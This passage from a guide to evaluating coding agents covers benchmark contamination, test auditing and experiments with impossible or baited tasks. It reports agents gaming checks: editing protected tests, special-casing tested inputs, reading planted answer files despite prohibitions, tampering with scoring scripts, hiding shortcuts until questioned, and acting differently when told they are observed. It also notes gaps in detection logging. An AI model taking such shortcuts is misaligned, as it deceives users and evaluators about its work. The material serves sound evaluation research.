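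A task in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, shows the advantage of looking at the submission first. The agent had to change how a library catalogue moves readers' notes from one book record to another, including how it counts the moves that fail because of a conflict. The official test contained one conflict, and the submission always returned 1 as the count. A test with two conflicts exposed the error. The example in the instructions mentioned one failure, so the agent may have misread them, and Yao and colleagues make no claim about intent. They also found that the program cancelled every move when only one conflicted, and a second test, with one conflicting note and one movable note, caught this.

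Across five benchmarks, they audited 4,487 submissions that had passed and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The share refuted ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where the audit covered only 28 submissions to two tasks. DeepSWE, with 43.5% refuted, accounts for 1,240 of the refutations. The share refuted across the other four benchmarks is about 19%.

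Most of these refutations depended on seeing a submission. On three of the benchmarks, an automated method that extends the tests in advance found only 9.9% of the violations that the individual audits found. Yao and colleagues' own analysis of the tasks, without any submissions, found 13.4%. They then audited up to three submissions per task and reran the resulting tests on the other submissions, which raised the figure to 72.4% at 15.4% of the cost of auditing every submission. But only about half of the refutations this method produced matched the results of the individual audits.

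The individual audits are not a neutral standard either. Language models write the tests and give the final verdict on them. The method also examines only submissions that passed, so it can lower an agent's score but cannot correct the rejection of a valid solution. If each submission faces different tests, a difference between two agents may partly reflect how thoroughly the auditor searched for failures. To compare agents fairly, an evaluator can collect all the confirmed tests for a task and run every submission against them. The 34.4% rate of unmet requirements includes honest omissions as well as shortcuts.

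### Writing held-out cases

Every held-out case should follow from a sentence in the specification. Invoices A, B and C leave much of the invoicing task's specification unchecked, including the rule that the program rounds only once, at the end.

SpecBench's held-out tests combine features. For example, a test could combine two currency conversions with a billing currency that has no smaller unit, using an invoice billed in yen with one line of 10.00 dollars, at 150.56 yen per dollar, and one of 10.00 euros, at 160.27 yen per euro. The correct total is 3,108 yen. A program that rounds each line before adding returns 3,109, and one that always keeps two decimals returns 3,108.30. Yao and colleagues found a real failure of this kind in a task about web cookies. The official tests checked that a program could import cookies and, separately, that it never sent secure cookies over an unencrypted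 connection. One submission passed both tests but lost the secure marking during import, so it would have sent an imported secure cookie over an unencrypted connection.

Boundary values are inputs just on either side of a point where the correct behaviour changes. A single line of 0.01 dollars, billed in euros, rounds to 0.00 at an exchange rate of 0.49 and to 0.01 at 0.51. A program that cuts off the extra decimals instead of rounding returns 0.00 for both. A rate of exactly 0.50 would make a bad test. The instruction doesn't say which way to round half a cent, so the test would add a requirement that correct programs may fail.

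An agent cannot store the answers in advance if the inputs are randomised. After the agent has finished, the evaluator might generate 200 invoices, such as one for 37.20 Swiss francs and 5.15 pounds, billed in euros at rates of 1.05 and 1.15. The correct total is 44.98, while the old addition gives 42.35. If the evaluator records the random seed, the number that determines the generator's output, anyone can repeat the test with the same invoices. Each invoice should include at least two currencies, since single-currency invoices cannot expose the lookup table.

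Some tests check a property that must hold across related inputs, so they need no known answer. For example, three lines of 1.04 dollars must give the same total as one line of 3.12 dollars. At a rate of 0.90, the program that rounds each line fails because it returns 2.82 for the first invoice and 2.81 for the second. The lookup table passes because the old addition gives 3.12 both times, but it fails a test of a different property. Changing the number of invoice A should leave the total at 145.00, but the lookup table then finds no match and returns 150.00. A program can satisfy such properties and still return wrong totals, so evaluators should also use cases with known answers.

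A reference implementation can supply those answers for any number of generated inputs. For the invoice in francs and pounds, the evaluator runs the maintainers' repaired program and the agent's program and checks that both return 44.98. The comparison should cover only what the specification requires. If the maintainers' program happens to print the lines in alphabetical order, comparing the printed invoices would reject a correct program that prints them in another order.

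This mistake is easy to make with less obvious details. One DeepSWE task asked for a flag showing whether a log window is following the newest entries, but didn't say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution set it to false in that case, while all 30 submissions set it to true. Yao and colleagues treat such cases as faults in the instruction. Under their rule, no submission should fail for missing a requirement that the instruction does not state and that more than half of the models fail to meet. They found at least one such requirement in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. They acknowledge that the rule can also excuse agents that understood an unstated requirement but skipped it because no test rewarded the work.

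## Experiments with altered and newly written tasks

An evaluator has to change the task to find out whether an agent depends on memory, because better tests cannot expose a remembered patch like the one in the invoicing example. The evaluator can alter a task that the model may have seen or write one that it can't have seen. If the agent solves the original but fails an altered version that needs the same skill, memory is a likely reason for its success on the original.

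### Evidence that models had seen the tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced fixes. The models must have seen some of the problems and solutions in training, but we can't tell from this how many they saw or how much that exposure raised their scores.

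Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the extent of leakage. They gave each model the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified task and revealed the issue (the bug report) piece by piece, without giving it access to the code. Human experts judged whether the replies contained task-specific information that the prompt had not supplied. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the patch or the tests. The lower figure is more convincing, because the higher one seems to include tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have guessed.

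In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested how well ten models could guess which file needed changing from only the name of a project and the text of an issue. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the issues | Right file named by o3 | Same, for issues that mention no file paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
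| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

(The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 53% for outside projects, slightly below the values in its chart.) So a model can name the right file for about half of the issues it is less likely to have seen. Human reviewers selected the Verified tasks, which may make them easier, but o3 did nearly as well on the other SWE-bench tasks. The largest drop comes with newer issues from the same projects, which suggests that the models had seen particular tasks. Liang and colleagues also conclude that models are biased towards SWE-bench's projects, but the small difference between the last two rows only weakly supports this.

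In another test, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to write them again. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the real fix on Verified tasks, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues. They also gave models only the code just before each changed passage. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks. This result is harder to interpret because some passages may be short enough to guess and the researchers report no comparison with newer tasks.

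*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) used a stricter test, in which the model had to name every file that the fix edits. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 65% of Verified tasks, 12.2% of 500 issues from BeetleBox (another collection of bugs), and 12% of 50 issues from September 2025. These figures probably exaggerate the gap between Verified and BeetleBox, because the BeetleBox fixes seem to edit more files. But the gap was still large when the model had to name only one correct file, which it did for 72.8% of Verified tasks and 43% of BeetleBox issues. When it also received a list of the project's files, it found at least one correct file slightly more often on issues from January 2025 (87.2%) than on Verified (83.6%). This contradicts the paper's claim that results on Verified are always better.

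Finding a file is only the first step of a repair, so these results do not show how many tasks an agent would fail without its memory. To learn that, researchers have to alter the tasks and run the agent again.

### Ways to change a task

Researchers used this method on language models before applying it to agents. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for addition in base 9, and *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) generated new versions of school maths problems from templates. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to the conditions of simple, well-known problems. Performance fell by more than 50% in some cases, and adding instructions or worked examples did not eliminate the drop.

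The table applies eight kinds of change to the invoicing task.

| Change | Example | Memorised solution it defeats | What else it may alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed or reworded surface | Rename the program's files and functions | A patch copied word for word | How easily the agent can find the bug |
| Altered constants | Use new amounts and exchange rates | Remembered totals, such as 145.00 | How often rounding matters |
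| Reversed or counterfactual rule | State the rates as dollars per euro | A patch that multiplies by the rate | Difficulty, if the rule goes against habit |
| Simplification | Remove the rounding rule and keep all decimals | A patch that still rounds | The skill being tested |
| Irrelevant addition | Give each line a weight in kilograms | An answer tied to the familiar wording | Reading effort, and what the task seems to ask for |
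| Template | Draw the currencies, rates and rounding unit at random | Any single stored answer | Difficulty, which varies between versions |
| Task from after the training cutoff | Use a bug that someone reported last month | The fix for that bug | The project, the kind of bug and the difficulty |
| Original, unpublished task | Write a new discount feature | Any existing fix, including copies online | Realism and the quality of the tests |

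The evaluator has to choose the change based on what the agent may have memorized. New amounts expose an agent that remembers 145.00, but not one that remembers the patch, because the patch works for any amounts. The weights in kilograms would not expose an agent that remembers the patch either.

If a change affects only names or wording, the original tests still apply once any changed names in them are updated. If it affects the correct behaviour, the evaluator also has to update the tests and the reference solution, then confirm that the new solution passes and the old patch fails. An agent that remembers the old patch might still notice the change and adapt its code, and it should pass because it has shown that it understands the new requirement. Task variants therefore detect agents that depend on memory, but not those that remember the old patch and can adapt it.

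### SWE-bench tasks under new names

Chen and colleagues applied four changes to SWE-bench Verified:

- One language model rewrites the issue, and another checks that no requirement is missing.
- A translation layer renames the project's files, functions and classes. For example, `QuerySet`, a class in the web framework Django, might become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. The layer translates the agent's commands back before they run, so the real project stays the same.
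- A program shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file wherever the order has no effect.
- An agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form, without changing what it does.

After shuffling or rewriting code, Chen and colleagues ran the official tests. They kept a version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Human reviewers also checked 100 random examples of each kind of change. The researchers generated three versions of each task from different random seeds and averaged the results. They generate new versions for each evaluation because later models could train on a fixed set of altered tasks.

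| Model | Original tasks passed | With new names only | With all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not reported | 42.3% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the other models' drops. Rewording the issue made no difference for the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score by 2 points. An evaluator who only paraphrased the issue would therefore have missed nearly all of the effect.

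The agents also worked longer on the altered tasks. GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions with all four changes, and spent more than 80% of the extra actions exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions on the original and 217 on the altered version, but submitted the same patch both times. On the original, it had searched for a familiar name in the right folder and found the bug almost at once.

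The new names take away two different advantages, knowing where Django keeps its code and remembering a fix, so the drop in pass rates measures reliance on familiarity of either kind. As with the remembered patch, whether that familiarity counts as ability depends on the claim the score is meant to support.

### Is the variant simply harder?

An agent with no memory of a task might still do worse on an altered version if the changes make it harder. For example, `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries and could slow down any programmer. A lower score on the altered version is evidence of memory only to the extent that the evaluator can rule out added difficulty.

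One control is to make the same changes to tasks that the model cannot have memorised:

drop due to familiarity ≈ drop on old tasks − drop on new tasks

Chen and colleagues ran this control on only one model, GPT-5.4-mini, using 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It passed 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, so the estimate is 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points. But if the changes had reduced the pass rate by the same proportion as on Verified, the agent would have lost only four or five tasks, and variation between runs could hide a loss of that size. The number of actions is better evidence because it covers all 110 tasks. It rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on Verified.

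Another control is to make the variant easier. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this with HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. Their agents had learned each game by trial and error, with its score as the reward, and were not language models. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the easier version stops all the cars. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents watch the paddle to judge where the ball is. The altered version keeps the paddle still while the ball approaches the agent.

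The researchers recruited more than 100 people to check that the variants were not harder. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variant for 15 minutes each. People's average scores were higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA was the most robust of the six deep-learning methods in this comparison, but its score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15.

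The human baseline is imperfect because everyone played the variant last and may have improved with practice. Fatigue could instead have lowered their scores, as Delfosse and colleagues suspect it did in Ms. Pac-Man, where people did worse in a new maze. Still, human practice can hardly explain why agents fail to cross an empty road. The size of the drop is a poor guide to how LLM agents would do, because they train on far more than a single game, but an evaluator can use the same design. For the invoicing task, several programmers who have never seen the project could each repair either the original or the variant. If the two groups succeed equally often and take about the same time, added difficulty probably doesn't explain an agent's drop. A reference solution can't replace the programmers, because it shows only that the variant is solvable. A cheaper baseline is an older model whose training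 ended before the maintainers published their fix.

Using several variants of each task reduces the risk that one flawed variant will mislead the evaluator. If an agent passes the original invoicing task and four of five variants, the evaluator should check the fifth for a confusing sentence or a broken test. Failing all five would be stronger evidence that the agent had memorized the original. But adding variants with the same kind of change does not help if that change always makes the task harder, which is why Chen and colleagues needed the newer tasks as well as their three versions.

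### Comparing results task by task

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once in their original form and once as variants.

| | Passes the variant | Fails the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the original | 50 | 18 |
| Fails the original | 6 | 26 |

It passes 68% of the originals and 56% of the variants. The 76 tasks with the same result in both forms give no information about which form is easier for the agent. If the form made no difference, each of the other 24 tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction:

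p = 2 × [C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

Here C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 24. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 44 such experiments. A standard test for two unrelated sets of tasks gives a higher p-value, about 0.08, because it ignores the pairing. The pass rate drops by 12 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 21.

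The test can show that the agent does better on the originals, but it can't show why. It also can't show that the agent memorised solutions to all 18 tasks it passed only as originals. The agent passed 6 tasks only as variants, probably through luck, and luck may also explain about as many of the 18. Repeated runs help to classify individual tasks. If the agent passes an original in five out of five runs and its variants in none, the evaluator has good reason to read those trajectories.

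Variants of one task share the same bug, so they do not count as independent pairs. The evaluator should first average the results across each task's variants and then compare the 100 averages with the results on the originals.

### Newly written tasks

Prathifkumar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 94% of SWE-bench's issues are older than the training cutoffs of the most common models, so the models may have trained on them. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live avoid this problem by regularly adding recent issues, but the resulting sets are small. The September 2025 SWE-rebench set has 50 tasks, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. The next generation of models can also train on each set, so a score means little without the dates of both the tasks and the model.

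A low score on new tasks doesn't show how much memory helped on the old ones, because the new tasks may also be harder. GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the newer tasks, which have different bugs from different projects. When Chen and colleagues altered the old tasks, the score fell by only 11 points, so familiarity probably explains less than half of the roughly 30-point difference. Comparing old tasks with altered versions is therefore a better way to measure how much an agent relied on recall, while new tasks are more useful for measuring what it can do without recall.

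A recent public issue usually comes with a public fix, which an agent with internet access might find during the run. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, uses tasks without a public fix. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, it has 113 original tasks for 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages, and the solutions were never submitted to those projects. Agents work without internet access, and handwritten checkers examine what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. In *DeepSWE*, a talk on the benchmark, Shi (2026) says it aims to test agents on substantial changes with no published solution to retrieve.

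The projects are public, so an agent may still benefit from knowing their code. The tests are new and nobody has used them in a real project, and Yao and colleagues found that some check requirements missing from the instructions. If the solutions become public, later models can train on them.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) limits the value of memory in another way. It has 69 tasks, 34 of them built from scratch. Each task is a series of large requests, and each step starts from the code the agent wrote in earlier steps. That code did not exist before the run, so a memorized patch is unlikely to fit it. The design also tests the quality of early decisions, because a poor one can make every later step harder.

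An agent can't pass an original task by recalling a solution, but it can still take other shortcuts. In *Building to the Test*, Ma and colleagues chose the Angular task partly because no library with the same structure should exist in the training data. Agents that could run the tests still often bypassed their own libraries.

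## Experiments with tasks that honest work cannot pass

When an agent takes an unexpected shortcut, the evaluator has to find it in the code or the trajectory and then decide whether it counts as one. Both steps are easier if the evaluator planted the shortcut. One method is to make the task impossible to pass honestly, so that every pass must come from a shortcut. Another is to leave an honest route open, add a shortcut such as a file of answers, and record whether the agent uses the shortcut. With either method, the share of runs in which the agent takes the shortcut is itself a result.

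### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified impossible by changing their tests. Suppose the specification implies that f(2) is 4, and a test contains `assert f(2) == 4`. A one-off change replaces this line with `assert f(2) == 5`. A conflicting change adds the new line but keeps the original, so the same input must produce two different outputs. In the invoicing task, a one-off change might require a total of 151.00 for invoice A instead of 145.00, and a conflicting change would require both.

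Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes, so the researchers had to check them. They ran each changed SWE-bench test on the original human fix and on an empty patch, which leaves the code as it was. Both should fail. If the fix passes, the change hasn't created a conflict, and if the empty patch passes, an agent can succeed by doing nothing. The researchers removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that let either patch pass. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in both versions. They also changed 103 hard LiveCodeBench tasks, but couldn't check these because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

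The check can miss a damaged test file. If a change stops the file from running, both patches fail and the task looks valid. An evaluator should also confirm that the original fix fails only the changed assertion.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to modify them and to stop if they found a flawed one. They could submit up to ten times, and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating, including passes achieved by editing the tests.

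### How often agents took the shortcut

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The specifications may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks. A contest problem defines the correct output exactly, while a bug report often leaves details open, so an agent may mistake a wrong expected value for a requirement.

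Zhong and colleagues found four types of shortcut. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote a special case for the tested input. Some changed how the program compares values so that the comparison always succeeded, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return a different result the second time it received the same input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all four types, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

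*ImpossibleBench* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but its results date from October 2025. Researchers have since run newer models on the same tasks. The *Truthgate* experiments used the LiveCodeBench tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran four models on 100 samples each. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) used seven of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and gave agents explicit options to stop, refuse or ask a human.

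| Source | Impossible tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | One-off LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 passed 2.9% |
| *Truthgate* | One-off LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 43%, Opus 5.5 5.6% and Haiku 5.5 3.3% |
| *Truthgate* | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | None of the three models passed any |
| Roth and colleagues | Sample from ImpossibleBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 passed 78–100% |
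| Zhang | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash edited the protected tests in 0 of 46 runs |

These results don't show whether newer models cheat more or less. Zhang counted only edits to the tests, so the count would have missed programs with special cases. Roth and colleagues give their range but not the instructions the agents received, and instructions can change the rate enormously. The *Truthgate* agents had permission to edit the tests, yet all their passes came from special cases. A single special case can't satisfy two contradictory assertions, which explains why none of these agents passed a conflicting task. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more often than the larger Opus 5.5.

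Some evidence suggests that the pass rate on impossible tasks measures a model's tendency to exploit the checker. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded it for exploiting the checker. The model's pass rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

### Instructions, access to the tests and permission to stop

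Zhong and colleagues varied the conditions to see what affects the rate.

| Change | Tasks | Effect on the cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92% to 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
| Option to stop and flag the task | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% |
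| Several submissions instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models: 33% to 38% |

The loosest instructions were to follow the specification, pass all tests and leave the tests unchanged. Special-casing a contradictory test arguably complies with these instructions, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when the researchers dropped the request to pass all tests. The strictest instructions were to look for flawed tests, to stop and explain any found, and not to adapt the code to pass them. Performance on the original tasks did not differ significantly between the sets of instructions.

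Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it can't prevent special-casing.

To give agents the option to stop, the researchers told them to submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the run. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. In Zhang's runs without added claims or pressure, the wording of the instructions also affected whether agents used such an option. Claude Fable 5.1 asked for a human in all 13 runs whose instructions described the tests as frozen and out of scope, but in none of the seven runs that offered the same option with wording from ImpossibleBench. It didn't edit the tests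 in any of these runs, so an evaluator shouldn't treat asking for help as the only honest response.

Adding one sentence to the instructions can also greatly reduce cheating. On 60 one-off tasks in the *Truthgate* experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times with the basic instructions. It cheated 8 times when warned that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 times when told "This session is recorded" and once when told not to special-case tests. The last instruction mentioned no observer, so the risk of detection probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Honest passes stayed about the same, but the comparison used only 30 original tasks and could have missed a small loss.

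Such a sentence has to be there from the start, because in 16 of the 55 *Truthgate* runs with a shortcut, the agent wrote the special case before running any tests. A long series of failures did not make cheating more likely.

Other agents respond less to instructions. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in tasks from ten categories, including mathematics, creative writing and board games. Adding "Don't cheat!" lowered GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%, and a reminder to solve the problem itself raised Gemini's score to 80%. In *BAITBENCH*, where the rates ranged from 21% to 76%, a rule about valid methods lowered them by only about 6 points on average.

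### Shortcuts beside an honest route

An impossible task can't show whether an agent would take a shortcut when honest work is also possible. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied this with machine-learning tasks in which the agent has to improve a model's score. The scoring script and the held-out data are in the agent's folder, so the agent can change how the script reports the score or let the training program read the held-out data. Atinafu and Cohen logged these two shortcuts separately. To detect tampering, they checked whether the script had changed and compared the reported score with a trusted calculation. To detect use of the held-out data, they logged which files the training program opened.

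They first used a scripted attacker that always tried both shortcuts. Scoring with a clean copy of the script stopped the tampering but not the use of held-out data, and blocking access to the data stopped its use but not the tampering. Only the two defences together stopped both. An evaluator who fixes one shortcut should therefore not assume that the others are gone.

Agents that were not instructed to cheat tampered with the scoring script in half the runs, and the log recorded no attempts to use held-out data. This is weak evidence about current agents because it covers three tasks and two small models. The researchers also pooled equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so the overall rate could mean that one design nearly always edited the script and the other almost never did. The log can miss files opened by a separate program, so some attempts to use held-out data may have gone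 unrecorded. The detectors raised no false alarms on a control agent, but that agent made no edits, so this result doesn't show how often they would flag an agent that changed the script for a harmless reason, such as printing more detail.

Roth and colleagues planted the shortcut in 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, by copying each task's reference solution and tests into a folder the agent could open. File watchers recorded every access. Without a warning, the five agents opened these files in 23% to 48% of runs. With a general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities, four agents' rates fell to 12–25%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 48% to 60%. When the instructions explicitly forbade reading the folder, Gemini still did so in 16% of runs.

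Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, since the watchers can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted. But some agents that opened a file may have been exploring rather than cheating, because the note in the folder describes the contents without forbidding anyone to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

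In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental shortcuts in existing tasks. They told agents to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without solving them as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a closer search of 395 candidates, they confirmed that agents could fool the checkers in 331 environments. The dataset contains 3,632 trajectories with shortcuts and 2,352 honest solutions from runs where agents weren't told to look for shortcuts. In 2,243 of the shortcut trajectories, the agent's program passed the tests without any real logic. Agents invented the expected output in 1,071 and read the checker's source or answer keys in 529. A trajectory can belong to several of these types.

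These counts show what agents can do when asked to cheat, not what they tend to do. Even with the request, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 runs, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An evaluator can measure an agent's tendency to cheat by running it in the same environments without the request, and can reuse the recorded shortcuts as seeded wrong solutions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains that the agents' reasoning in the original recordings refers to the request. An evaluator testing a monitor should use the dataset's versions without these references.

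### Adding such cases to a suite

The number of impossible tasks matters more than their share of the suite. Each run normally starts with an empty history, so the agent can't tell how many of the other tasks are impossible. If it takes no shortcuts in 20 independent impossible tasks, the upper limit on its true shortcut rate is still 14% at 95% confidence. With 60 tasks, the limit falls to about 5%. Evaluation designers could therefore add about 60 impossible tasks to a suite of 300 ordinary ones, basing each on a different ordinary task.

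Evaluators must keep results on impossible tasks out of the ability score. Suppose two agents each solve 200 of the 300 ordinary tasks, but one also passes 22 of the 60 impossible tasks and the other passes none. A pooled score would be 62% for the agent that cheated and 56% for the one that didn't. Evaluators should instead report an ability score of 67% for both, with shortcut rates of 37% and 0%.

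A weak agent may also have a low shortcut rate because it can't find or carry out the shortcut. Phan and colleagues found that older models discovered fewer of the planted clues and cheated less often after discovering one. Recording discovery separately from use shows whether a low rate comes from not finding the shortcut or from not using it once found. For an impossible task, the agent's result on the original version of the task gives a rough idea of whether it understood the problem.

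On an impossible task, a pass is the most reliable sign of a shortcut. To locate the shortcut, the evaluator can run the tests twice afterwards, once as the agent left them and once from a clean copy. If only the first run passes, the agent changed the tests or something they depend on. If both pass, the shortcut is probably in the program. The *Truthgate* rules, which searched the record for signs such as edited tests or copied test values, caught only 27 of 55 shortcuts. They missed special cases that did not contain the tested values, such as code that treated all-zero inputs differently.

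The log should also include every write, because an agent can undo a change before the run ends. In three *Truthgate* runs, the agent disabled the impossible assertion, ran the tests and then restored it. If the evaluator plants an answer file, the log should record every read of that file, and ideally the logging should run outside the agent's environment. The evaluator can also put a distinctive wrong answer in the file. If the real total for an invoice is 312.40, the file might give 318.07, and a program that returns 318.07 has almost certainly used the file.

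Every impossible task needs an honest option, such as a fixed phrase or a tool for reporting a conflict, which the instructions can offer. The evaluator should offer it on ordinary tasks too, because otherwise its presence would reveal which tasks are impossible. Reporting a conflict is an honest outcome on an impossible task but a failure on an ordinary one. An agent that flags every task would have a shortcut rate of zero, so the report should include how often the agent flags ordinary tasks. On an impossible task, it is also honest to implement the specification correctly and fail the changed test.

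The evaluator can then ask the agent for a final report on what it changed and why. In all 55 *Truthgate* runs with a shortcut, the agent disclosed it when asked. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 accounted for 52 of these runs and had not mentioned the shortcut in any of them before being asked. A disclosed shortcut still counts towards the shortcut rate, but it makes sense to count disclosed shortcuts separately as well, because a user could act on the disclosure.

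### Broken tasks, suspicious agents and temptation

Phan and colleagues object that an agent may see an obviously impossible task as broken and try to repair it. They reran another group's chess test, in which the agent could secretly consult a chess program. That group had told the agent that the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do on its own. Phan and colleagues changed this to chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to 0%, with 20 games in each condition. The original wording may also have suggested that using a chess program was fair.

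Contradictory tests can be ambiguous in the same way. One ImpossibleBench task asked for a fix that replaced outdated option names, but the changed test expected the program to prefer an outdated one. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and cited compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, and the model they used as a monitor accepted the explanation. Such contradictions also occur by mistake, and the audit in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found 15 tasks with them. An agent therefore has some reason to expect bad tests in ordinary work, but also some reason to think the test is right and the instruction is out of date.

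An evaluator can reduce the ambiguity by stating that the specification takes priority and by choosing the wrong value carefully. For invoice A, 150.00 is a poor choice because the old program returns it, so an agent might think the maintainers want to keep the old behaviour. 151.00 is better because no sensible reading of the instruction gives that value. But explicit rules also make cheating less likely, and Phan and colleagues warn that they can hide how an agent behaves without them. Running the same tasks with and without the explicit rule would show how much the agent depends on it.

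Agents may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Only one of 570 *Truthgate* runs without a monitoring notice contained a remark that the task looked like a test, but the record didn't include the models' private reasoning. In CheatBench, agents that suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 75% of runs, compared with 62% for the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion has no effect, because finding the bait gives an agent more opportunity both to become suspicious and to cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5's response to "This session is recorded" shows that cues about observation can affect behaviour. However, when the researchers added a tool that they falsely described as unrecorded, the model didn't use it to cheat.

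The hardest limitation to overcome is that cheating rates measured under temptation do not carry over to ordinary work. The four models that passed 78–100% of the impossible tasks in Roth and colleagues' comparison hacked at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, where honest solutions can pass. Cheating rates also depend on the kind of temptation. GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate of the four on the impossible tasks but opened the planted Terminal-Bench files most often. Agents cheated more in ImpossibleBench when the original task was easier, while the planted files tempted agents more on harder tasks. A plausible reason is that an agent must understand the code to fool a contradictory test, whereas a ready-made solution saves the most work when the task is hard.

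The harness can affect how often an agent cheats. In CheatBench, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of runs with its developer's own harness and in 97% with a general one. An evaluator can use a shortcut rate to compare agents, or versions of one agent, under the same conditions. Subtracting that rate from an ability score would be a mistake, because most ordinary tasks can be passed honestly.

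## Audits of checkers, and how to build a deterministic one

All of these experiments used a checker to determine which runs passed, and even a deterministic checker can be wrong. Auditors have found both false accepts and false rejects in widely used benchmarks, and many of the causes are avoidable.

### Ten benchmarks against a checklist

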